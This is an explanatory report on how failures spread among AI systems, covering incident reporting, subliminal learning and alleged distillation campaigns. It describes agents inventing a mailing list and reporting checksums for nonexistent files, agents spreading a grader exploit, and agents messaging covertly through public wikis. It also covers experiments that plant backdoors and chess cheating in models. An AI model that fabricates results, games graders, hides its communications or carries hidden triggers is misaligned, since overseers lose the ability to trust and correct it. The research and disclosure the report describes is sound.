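# Contagion and cascading failures among AI systems, and the disclosure and incident-reporting rules that could reveal them

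## How failures spread between AI systems, and what a report can show

AI systems increasingly depend on one another. Developers train models on text that other models wrote. Companies run agents, which are AI models that use tools in a loop to act over many steps, and these agents exchange messages and files. Many products are also built on the same few base models. A failure in one system can therefore appear in others, and stopping it requires knowing whether it spread between the systems or they all had the same weakness from the start.

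One small example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file store. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event in San Francisco when OpenAI's o3 made up a mailing list of 93 people. It told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, all four agents then searched for the contacts for four days, while people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. The agents had recorded the list in their stored memories, and AI Digest notes that o3 reported checksums for files that did not exist.

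This is contagion, in which a failure or behaviour passes from one AI system to another that would not otherwise have had it. This case is easy to recognise because no other agent would have arrived at the number 93 alone.

A cascade is a chain in which one system's failure causes the next system's failure, not necessarily of the same kind. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of a power cut that takes down the internet, which in turn causes further power cuts. A cascade among agents usually happens because one agent produces a wrong output and the next accepts it as valid input. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, cites an experiment on a chain of three agents that planned, executed and criticised a task. A flawed plan at the first step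 was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

In a common-cause failure, several systems that share a model, supplier or method fail in similar ways with nothing passing between them, as could happen after a faulty update to a base model. This calls for a different remedy from a failure that spreads from one system to another. If someone had shut down o3 before it invented the list, the other three agents would have had nothing to search for, but shutting down one customer's system would not protect the other customers of a faulty base model.

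Adding more systems does not help either. If ten agents each have an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of failing on a given day, all ten fail together about once in a hundred billion billion days. If they also share a model with a one-in-a-thousand daily chance of a bad update that breaks every agent, the daily chance that all ten fail together is at least one in a thousand. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) contains a general proof that, under a standard class of risk measures, such a common shock counts in full no matter how many agents there are.

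### The routes

Failures spread most slowly through training. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers also use other synthetic data, meaning training data that a model generated. Kolt and colleagues point out that developers also train models on such data unintentionally, because model outputs enter public data collections and people hired to label training data sometimes have a model do the work. Errors could then compound from one generation of models to the next. Synthetic data degrades models only in some circumstances, and it was central to the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. But developers who want to filter it out have difficulty detecting it, and a student can acquire a teacher's trait even from data that does not visibly express the trait, which researchers call subliminal learning.

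Messages spread failures faster. Reid and colleagues observe that developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind an instruction, so an agent tends to treat a request from another agent as legitimate. Agents also drift towards the answer most of their peers give. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems. One agent discovered an exploit in the system that graded the answers. The exploit spread through a shared library of successful submissions and later through direct messages, and a group of agents adopted it under competitive pressure despite some early reluctance. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. In this experiment, both the first case and the way it spread are known. But all the agents faced the same flawed grader,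 so some of them might have found the exploit unaided.

Agents can communicate without addressing one another by leaving files where others find them, as the empty mailing list shows. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes agents on a web-research benchmark that discovered they could edit public wikis and spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages there. OpenAI agents also used a shared message board during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Leaving credentials in shared files is more dangerous than leaving messages, because a password lets one compromised agent act with another's permissions.

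Dependence on a shared model or supplier produces common-cause failures, in which a defect passes from the supplier to each customer but not between customers. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, warn that one compromised model, software library or update channel can affect many otherwise separate organisations. Operators often cannot list everything their AI systems depend on, because the tools for doing so are immature.

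Buying from different suppliers protects less than it seems to. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers pick identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The AI Village's agents came from more than one company, and the false list still spread among them.

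### How much of this anyone has observed

The general case for worrying about spread relies heavily on analogy. Kolt and colleagues argue that AI systems and their surroundings form complex systems, in which many parts interact and damage to a few can have outsized effects. Their best evidence for cascades comes from power grids and other physical networks. They write only that similar dynamics "could—and perhaps already do" arise in AI. They also cite evidence of spread within a single model, rather than between systems: a model that produces insecure code tends to misbehave in unrelated contexts too.

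*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) explicitly uses hypothetical scenarios to examine what could go wrong when many AI agents interact in an electricity grid and a welfare administration. The possible failures include herding in energy markets and an unofficial ranking of citizens that no one designed. The paper's observed evidence comes from its literature review. In one laboratory experiment described there, agents built from the same model played a naming game, and the whole population adopted a harmless convention once the minority using it reached a critical size.

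Other reviewers also find little evidence on how failures spread between AI systems. Of the 226 sources that Thapa and colleagues examined, 23 dealt with propagation across systems, while 157 dealt with new capabilities for attack and defence. They call the evidence on propagation "comparatively sparse" and say this is because such cascades are hard to observe. *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 paper, also notes that little is known about which failures emerge when agents run continuously among people and other agents. Part of the reason may be that there have been few cascades to observe. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents on purpose, although agents working for different employees could still interact through shared documents, calendars and code. The risk is plausible and contagion does happen in experiments, but no one knows how often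 it happens between companies' ordinary commercial systems.

### Ten companies, one failure

A count of failures by itself shows very little about their origin. Suppose ten companies report that their customer-service agents have begun to grant refunds that no policy allows, and eight of the ten use the same base model. How strongly this implicates the model depends on its market share, which the reports do not contain. If 80% of all such companies use the model, eight or more of the ten would be using it about two times in three, even if the fault had nothing to do with the model. If 30% use it, eight or more would be using it by chance about once in 630 times.

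Even the second result would not rule out contagion. The base model might have made its users' agents susceptible to a hostile message, which then went from one company to the next. The other two companies also need explaining. To sort this out an investigator needs further facts:

- Dates. When did each failure begin, as opposed to when the company noticed or reported it? Eight failures within an hour of a model update suggest a common cause, while a sequence that follows the companies' contacts suggests contagion. Neither pattern is conclusive, because agents can pass a failure on in minutes and companies may install the same bad update on different days.
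- Versions of the model, the instructions and the tools. Companies that used the same base model and had no trouble are as informative as those that failed, particularly if they were still on the previous version.
- Contacts: which agents exchanged messages or had access to the same files, tools and credentials, and in what order.
- Training sources. The two odd companies may use a model that its developer distilled from the suspect one. Only the model lineage, the record of which models, checkpoints and model-generated data a model was built from, would show that.
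- The exact form of the failure. Two agents that make the same common mistake prove little, given how often unrelated models do so. Two agents that cite the same invented clause of a refund policy almost certainly have a source in common.
- What people did. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, some agents appeared to be plotting to escape human control. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* recounts that people later came forward as the authors of some of the most alarming posts.

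Suppose the eight failures began within an hour of an update on Tuesday, and an eleventh company that had not installed the update had no trouble. Suppose also that the other two companies' agents failed on Thursday, after they received a file from one of the eight containing an invented refund clause. Then the first eight failures had a common cause, and the other two were contagion. An investigator could check for contagion by rerunning the two agents with and without the file. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which models failures among agents as an epidemic, proposes a similar replay of naturally occurring failures to find out whether its artificial ones resemble them.

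The reproduction number, a term from epidemiology, is the average number of new cases that each case causes. An outbreak grows when the number is above one and dies out when it is below one. In the refund example, ten cases caused two new ones, so the number is 0.2. Someone who mistook a common cause for contagion and traced all ten cases to a single first case would count nine transmissions and get 0.9, close to the point at which an outbreak sustains itself.

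*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* describes a similar number, a "branching ratio" for a fleet of agents. One part covers technical compromise through shared tools or credentials, and the other covers persuasion, in which an agent goes along with a message without being hacked. Under a stated condition, the two parts add. If each were 0.6, an auditor who examined only the technical links would wrongly conclude that any outbreak must die out, because the full ratio would be 1.2. Separating the fleet into segments and using different models would lower the ratio.

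These results come from modelled fleets, and such quantities are hard to measure in real ones. In the epidemic study, no failure started in 20 trials under normal conditions, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as 13.9%. Among a thousand agents, that could mean up to 139 first cases.

### Who learns what, and when

No single company in the refund example could have worked out the answer. Each has its own logs, and Reid and colleagues note that such records are not combined across organisations by default, so no single participant can see contagion in a population of agents. Somebody has to bring the facts together, and those facts can leave a company in four main ways.

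| Kind of reporting | Who learns | What they learn | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Everyone, including competitors and attackers | What the company chooses to publish | When the company chooses, if at all |
| Mandatory incident reporting | A regulator, which may or may not publish | What the law asks for, about events serious enough to qualify | By a legal deadline, often before the cause is known |
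| Confidential near-miss reporting | A trusted body, which passes on general lessons | Errors and narrow escapes that the people involved would not publish | Soon after the event for the body, later for everyone else |
| Independent investigation | Investigators first, then usually the public | Causes, from records that the investigators examine themselves | Months later, as a rule |

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses matter for contagion because a failure may pass through several systems harmlessly before it reaches one where it does damage, and reports of harm alone would leave out the earlier systems. Confidentiality makes people more willing to report near misses, but if the body collecting the reports removes names and dates before sharing its findings, it also removes the details that would link one company's case to another's.

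Mandatory reports reach the authorities sooner and do not depend on goodwill. Kolt and colleagues mention the European Union's AI Act, which requires detailed records for certain high-risk systems and provides for incident reports, but note that officials must still decide how to interpret the information they receive. Ten reports could each accurately describe a wrongly granted refund, but if they left out the model version and the list of contacts, the regulator would know no more than it did at the start of the example.

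An independent investigator with access to all ten companies' logs could do much better, but only after the event. Kolt and colleagues argue that when harm spreads exponentially, delay multiplies the damage, whereas the burden of acting early often grows only in proportion to the precautions taken. A regulator may therefore have to choose between recalling an update and cutting the links between companies before anyone knows which would work.

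## A student model acquires its teacher's traits from unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported subliminal learning in a July 2025 paper of that name, which *Nature* published in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. If harmful traits spread this way, a company could read all its training data and still miss them.

### The number experiment

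The experiment uses two copies of one model. Researchers tell the first copy, the teacher, that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. They do this in a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation. They then ask the teacher to continue short lists of random numbers, and discard any answer that isn't made up entirely of numbers in the right format. Next they fine-tune the second copy, the student, by training it a little further to produce the remaining answers. The student never receives the system prompt. Finally, they ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways and count how often it answers "owl".

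Students of the owl teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Code and step-by-step maths solutions also transmitted traits. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but less consistent in other models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found it in Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

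Comparison students train on numbers from the same model without the owl prompt, so training on numbers cannot by itself explain the difference. Hadley and Gultepe note in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect. Changing the student's base model also destroyed it. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues mention in *Beyond Owls* (2026) that the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

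The same method passed on misalignment, here meaning a tendency to give harmful or malicious answers. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher until it misbehaved across many subjects. Its students became misaligned too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations from the training data. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) later measured a large effect in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, where a student trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers gave malicious responses 29.55% of the time.

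### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that suggests why the shared base model matters. It assumes that teacher and student start with the same weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The teacher takes one small step that strengthens the trait, and the student then takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs, whatever the inputs. Under these conditions, the change in the student's weights either points partly in the same direction as the change in the teacher's or lies at right angles to it. To a first approximation, then, imitating the teacher on unrelated material cannot move the student away from the trait.

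*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) gives the algebra behind this. Before the student's step, Δ is the only difference between the two models. If Δ is small, their outputs differ by roughly JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. Training closes this gap by changing each weight in proportion to its effect on the outputs, so the student's step is proportional to JᵀJΔ (Jᵀ is J with rows and columns swapped). The overlap between that step and Δ is therefore proportional to ΔᵀJᵀJΔ, the squared length of JΔ. This is never negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs that the student copies.

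Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, which both start at 0, and its output on the training material is u + 2v. Learning the trait moves the teacher's weights to 0.3 and 0.1, so the teacher's output becomes 0.5 while the student's is still 0. To close the gap, the student moves in the direction (0.5, 1.0). The overlap with the teacher's move is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.25, so the student has moved partly towards the trait. If the student had started at u = 1, its output would have been 1, above the teacher's 0.5. It would then have moved in the direction (−0.5, −1.0), partly away from the trait, with an overlap of −0.25.

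Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs that have no assigned meaning, which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) calls ghost outputs. The teacher trains on digits. The student starts from the same random weights and trains only to match the teacher's ghost outputs on random noise. It then classifies digits well above chance, although it never received a digit image or a label. Madl's students with different starting weights stayed at chance.

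The theorem covers only one small training step and does not predict how much of a trait will transfer. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) checked the digit network throughout training and found that the student's steps stayed weakly aligned with the trait. That supports extending the theorem to many steps, at least in this network. But the approximation becomes inaccurate when the teacher has moved far from the starting point. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that transfer weakens in that case.

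A student that starts from the same weights as its teacher may still acquire little of the teacher's trait, because its training update can be at right angles to the teacher's. In a study that compared quantum networks with ordinary ones, Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then trained students only on the teachers' outputs for handwritten digits. Among the ordinary networks, convolutional ones (a standard design for images) passed on almost none of the confusion, while a narrow network of a simpler design passed on about 41% of it.

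Two other gaps in the theorem matter more for language models. The theorem assumes that a training step changed the teacher's weights, so it does not strictly apply to the owl teacher, which was only prompted. It also does not cover students that start from different weights than the teacher, so it neither guarantees nor rules out that a trait will reach them.

### How a preference gets into numbers

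Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose an explanation for how traits transfer when the teacher gets them from a prompt. As a language model processes text, it produces intermediate results called activations. Adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to these activations can push the model's answers towards a topic. Blank and colleagues found that a prompt about loving an animal acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher writes. Removing the vector from the teacher as it wrote stopped nearly all of the transfer. Their account also predicts which traits will transfer. Steering could not make the model favour raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not acquire those preferences either.

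The link between the vector and the numbers seems largely accidental. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Google's Gemma 2B and 1.3 times stronger in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Noise should have weakened it if transfer depended on meaningful associations between the trait and numbers, such as cats having nine lives. Accidental links would also explain why the student usually needs the same base model as the teacher, since an unrelated model would not share them.

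Hadley and Gultepe's prompted students did not appear to have learned a steering vector, which conflicts with Blank and colleagues' account. But the two teams compared their students with different vectors. Blank and colleagues built theirs from the effect of the animal prompt while the model handled number requests. Hadley and Gultepe used requests such as "Tell me about cats", so their vector may represent something else. However, Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on the prompted teacher's numbers. The steering-vector account is well supported for the Qwen and Gemma 3 models that Blank and colleagues studied, but it may not hold for every model.

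Models also differ in how much the order of the numbers matters. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number appeared. In Pythia-160M, a very small model, 40–92% of the transfer remained, compared with only 5–36% in four larger OLMo models. The OLMo results are closer to the earlier result from shuffling.

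### Ordinary sentences

Few companies train chatbots on random numbers, so it matters more whether traits can pass through ordinary prose. Gisler and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 nano a prompt about loving an animal and told it to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. Another model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the team discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 or contained words related to the animal. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 examples and compared it with a copy trained on paraphrases from a teacher without the prompt.

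Students of the dolphin teacher chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the comparison students, and students of the eagle teacher chose eagles 11.1 points more often. For elephants and wolves the increase was under 3 points, and for owls it was not statistically significant.

The team then had the teachers paraphrase insults about their own favourite animals, for example that dolphins are vicious bullies. Training on these paraphrases still raised the students' preference for dolphins by 18.1 points and for eagles by 12.8. Students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults showed no significant increase, so frequent mention of dolphins did not cause the effect. A second check found that the teacher had softened the insults in only seven dolphin paraphrases, 0.3% of the accepted sample. This is strong evidence that the wording alone can transmit a trait,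 although the study covered only animals and one small model, and found only two large effects.

### What the student copies

In the experiments so far, the student is mostly trained to imitate text that the teacher wrote. Developers also train students on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), which contain much more information than the text alone. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only rates it.

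Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, compared all three methods using misaligned teachers and models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. Misalignment passed to the student with every method. On-policy distillation transmitted about as much as training on the teacher's full probabilities over the teacher's text, and both transmitted more than training on that text alone. In on-policy distillation the student writes the training text, so an inspector who read it would find none of the teacher's writing.

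The researchers also kept the teacher fixed and varied the training material. The material affected how much misalignment the student acquired, but the teacher determined where it appeared most strongly. For example, a teacher that had learned to give harmful advice tended to produce students that gave harmful advice on other subjects too. Training with an aligned teacher could reverse the student's misalignment.

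Learning from probabilities also takes less data. Tang and colleagues found that a few hundred distinct texts, each used several times, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 texts did.

### Whether the effect depends on LoRA

Many of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning, where every weight is adjusted. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains two thin tables of numbers for each large table of weights. The product of the thin tables is added to the large one. The rank is the thin tables' shorter dimension. For a table of 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, which contains 16 million weights, LoRA at rank 8 trains 64,000 numbers.

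Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). In Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Transfer weakened above and below these ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no subliminal learning under full fine-tuning. The original results with GPT models cannot show whether the effect depends on LoRA, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

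Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the peak at middle ranks to the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. The best learning rate depends on the rank. When they tuned it for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose from 1 to 256. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher prompted to love cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time.

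Constraints other than LoRA can also have this effect. When Feng and colleagues added a penalty for large weight changes to high-rank students that had barely acquired the trait, transfer became strong. More examples also strengthened it, as long as they were not repeats. Full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more data than LoRA at rank 2. The team's explanation is that all these measures favour simple solutions, and that a general liking for cats may be a simpler way to reproduce the numbers than many small adjustments.

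Other researchers have observed transfer under full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues found it in Pythia-160M using stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm, with which Blank and colleagues had found no transfer. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also reports it, from a teacher whose trait came from a steering vector instead of a prompt.

Subliminal learning failed to appear under full fine-tuning in experiments that used chat models with several billion parameters, prompted teachers and roughly 10,000 to 26,000 examples. Full fine-tuning did produce it in experiments that used a tiny model with a fine-tuned teacher, steered teachers, or much more data. It is therefore not purely an artefact of LoRA, though LoRA makes it much stronger at the scale of most experiments. A developer that fully fine-tunes on a very large dataset should not assume that it is safe from the effect.

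Nief and colleagues found a more serious limit, which is that a trait's expression can depend heavily on the system prompt. One student model, trained on numbers from a wolf teacher under Qwen's default system prompt, named wolves 50.4% of the time with that prompt. Without a system prompt, the rate was 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%. A company might therefore get rid of an unwanted trait by changing the system prompt, but a tester who used a different prompt from the one in training could miss a trait that customers would later encounter.

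### Skills, backdoors and images

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a student can acquire something more complex than a liking for owls, which is easy to produce with a prompt. They chose a skill that the student could not already have had. They generated a small random neural network that turns four numbers into four others, and fine-tuned a Qwen teacher on 50,000 examples of what it did. They then collected word lists and answers to everyday instructions from the teacher, removed all digits and words related to the task, and trained the student on the rest. The student's predictions accounted for 38% of the variation in the random network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best simple linear formula.

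This worked only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens. A student that learned from the text alone accounted for none of the variation, although it learned the right answer format. But text alone was enough to improve an existing skill. A student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1% after it trained on unrelated answers from a teacher that had been trained to count letters, and a variant of LoRA raised this to 59.8%. A control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%.

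The team also planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of those with male names. In another experiment, a steering vector made the teacher cheat at chess, a form of reward hacking, for instance by overwriting the board state. Students trained on this teacher's numbers attempted to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the cheating vector.

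Traits can also pass from text to images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on number sequences using Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles both text and images. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representation of unrelated pictures shifted towards that of pictures showing the teacher's trait. The team then used some of these students to interpret prompts for an image generator. When the student's teacher had the cat trait, the generator drew a cat 8.9 percentage points more often in response to "My favorite cute creature." Traits involving colours and artistic styles hardly appeared in the images.

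The controls cast some doubt on what the student acquires, because students seemed to pick up the topic of cats more than an opinion about them. Students named cats as an animal they love in 39% of answers when their teachers were prompted to hate cats and 42% when their teachers were prompted to love them, compared with 8% for the original model. The teacher's opinion did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the time if their teachers admired it and 3% of the time if their teachers were hostile to it.

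### Different base models

If traits can pass through unrelated data only when teacher and student share a base model, they can spread this way only among models built from that base model. Otherwise, they could spread across the industry.

Draganov and colleagues reported transfer between different base models in a setting they call phantom transfer. As Feng and colleagues describe it, the teacher answers ordinary instructions under a prompt about liking a target, such as the United Kingdom. Rules and an AI judge then remove answers that refer to the target. The judge knows the target and flags even subtle signs of it. Students built on other base models can still acquire the preference. But later investigation found that AI judges and human readers can often identify the preference from the remaining answers. Those answers probably still contain faint signs of the trait that any model could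 learn from. That makes phantom transfer a failure of filtering, not evidence that accidental links can pass between unrelated models.

Tang and colleagues systematically ran a stricter test, using number sequences, on small Pythia models. These models come in versions that differ only in their starting weights, only in the order of their training data, or in both. They counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did.

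| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

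Even the smallest of these shares is well above chance, so the effect does not require a shared base model, but it is far weaker without one. Liu and colleagues, who worked with larger models, also found much weaker transfer between models than within one.

Madl found strong transfer between separately trained models when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities with only the favoured word masked out. A teacher that favoured "owl" also gave higher probabilities to related words such as "eagle". Because language models represent related words in similar ways, a student that learns to give "eagle" a higher probability does the same for "owl". Students built on the teacher's own base model gave the favoured word an average probability of 0.53, and those built on an independently trained model gave it 0.58. When Madl also masked the 100 most closely related tokens in a test on one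 base model, the probability fell from 0.49 to 0.03.

Cloud and colleagues' conclusion therefore roughly holds for number sequences, where strong transfer needs a shared base model. It does not hold when the student learns from prose or probabilities that still contain related words. Companies that distil another developer's model are likely to use prose, because they want the model's abilities.

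In nearly all these experiments, researchers planted the trait deliberately. Madl reports one result from a released model, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which uses hedging words such as "usually" more than its base model does. He distilled a student from it with the relevant word removed, and the word still became 1.7 times as likely as in the base model. Askin and colleagues cite work on a production training pipeline in which filtering out episodes of reward hacking did not remove the misalignment that followed. These cases suggest that the effect occurs outside artificial set-ups, but they don't show how often it does harm.

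### Detection

Reading the data can reveal the trait in phantom transfer, at least sometimes, but not in the stricter settings. Cloud and colleagues found that AI judges could not detect the trait in the number sequences, and that a model did not pick up the trait when given the sequences in its prompt.

Other checks use a model to examine the data. Hadley and Gultepe computed the gradients, the weight changes that training on the data would cause. For steered teachers, the gradients pointed partly towards the teacher's steering vector. Data from prompted teachers showed no such trace, and activations revealed nothing in either case. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents SALVE, a tool that searches for the system prompt that would make the training data most likely. For numbers from a teacher prompted to love cats, it recovered a prompt that mentions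 cats. SALVE also recovered the trait when the researchers mixed in unrelated data, as long as the mixture still changed the student.

Researchers can also look for the trait in the student's weights. Amjith and colleagues' "weight lens" shows which words the weight changes from fine-tuning promote, and it identified the trait of nearly every student. Madl's tool, distill-lint, compares a student with its base model and flags words that have become unusually likely.

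Madl also tried to predict transfer before training the student. His measure, coverage, is the cosine of the angle between the student's first training step and Δ, the theorem's symbol for the teacher's change. Coverage predicted transfer almost perfectly in the digit network. It failed to predict the transfer of favoured words in language models, because those traits pass through similarities between words, which separately trained models have in common. An auditor who took low coverage as a sign of safety would have been wrong in every comparison Madl made between different base models.

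Traits that aren't tied to particular words are even harder to block or detect. Madl trained a teacher model to be sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users' false claims, and masked words such as "yes" and "wrong" during the student's training. The student still acquired about 63% of the habit, and four audits failed to detect it in two model families.

| Check | What the auditor needs | Known or likely gap |
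|---|---|---|
| Reading the data | The training data | Traits with no readable trace |
| Hadley and Gultepe's gradient check | The data, the base model's weights and a steering vector for the suspected trait | Prompted teachers |
| SALVE | The data and the base model's weights | Probably skills and backdoors that a short prompt cannot describe |
| Weight lens | The base model's weights and the student's changes to them | So far tested on simple concepts and LoRA |
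| Coverage | The teacher's and base model's weights and the distillation data | Most traits in real language models |
| distill-lint | The student's and base model's weights | Behaviour that no single word signals |

Preventing the transfer requires control over training. Liu and colleagues penalised the student whenever it drifted too far in the direction of a given trait, which cut malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of performance on the main task. But they had to know which trait to guard against. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) lists inoculation prompting among existing methods. The developer adds the teacher's trait-inducing prompt to the training examples, which also requires knowing the trait.

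A business that uses a model through a commercial interface has neither the model's weights nor its training data. It can only test how the model behaves, and would discover the French backdoor only if it happened to compare female names with male ones. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where training data came from and testing the model that generated it. For traits that no audit detects, Madl recommends oversight of the teacher and the training pipeline. Both approaches require knowing which model was the teacher, and the student's developer may not disclose that.

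## Finding out which models were trained on which

A developer that trains its model on a competitor's outputs has little reason to disclose it, especially if the competitor forbids the practice. Most public claims about undisclosed distillation therefore come from the companies that own the teacher models. Those companies can see who sent requests to their models, but not how the student was trained.

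### What the developers allege

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting the abilities of its Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly used proxy services that resell it. A single request usually looked harmless, but Anthropic recognised the campaigns because variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

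Anthropic linked the accounts to companies by comparing internet addresses, payment methods and the technical data attached to each request. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic released a new Claude model, and MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic described these records but did not publish them, so outsiders cannot check the attributions.

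In June, Anthropic told two US senators that Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. By September, the company was accusing seven Chinese developers, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
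|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure |

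The campaigns were mostly aimed at Claude's step-by-step reasoning, which is valuable for training. Anthropic keeps the raw reasoning on its servers and sends the customer only a "thinking signature", a reference that its systems use to look up the reasoning. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text.

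Account records are better evidence of who sent a request than of what happened to the answer. Anthropic claims that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but does not explain how it identified those models. It may have learned some of this from the developers' requests. SenseTime, for instance, allegedly used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs.

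Some of the alleged distillation would not show up in any account owned by the student's developer. SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors that had logged other people's conversations with Claude. Such a buyer may not know exactly which model wrote the text, and the teacher's owner sees only the original customer.

Other American developers and the US government have made similar accusations. In February, OpenAI wrote to a congressional committee about "multi-stage pipelines" that combine extraction, data cleaning and further training, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Google cited an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. On 8 September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, MeriTalk reported. Anthropic has accused all of them except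 StepFun.

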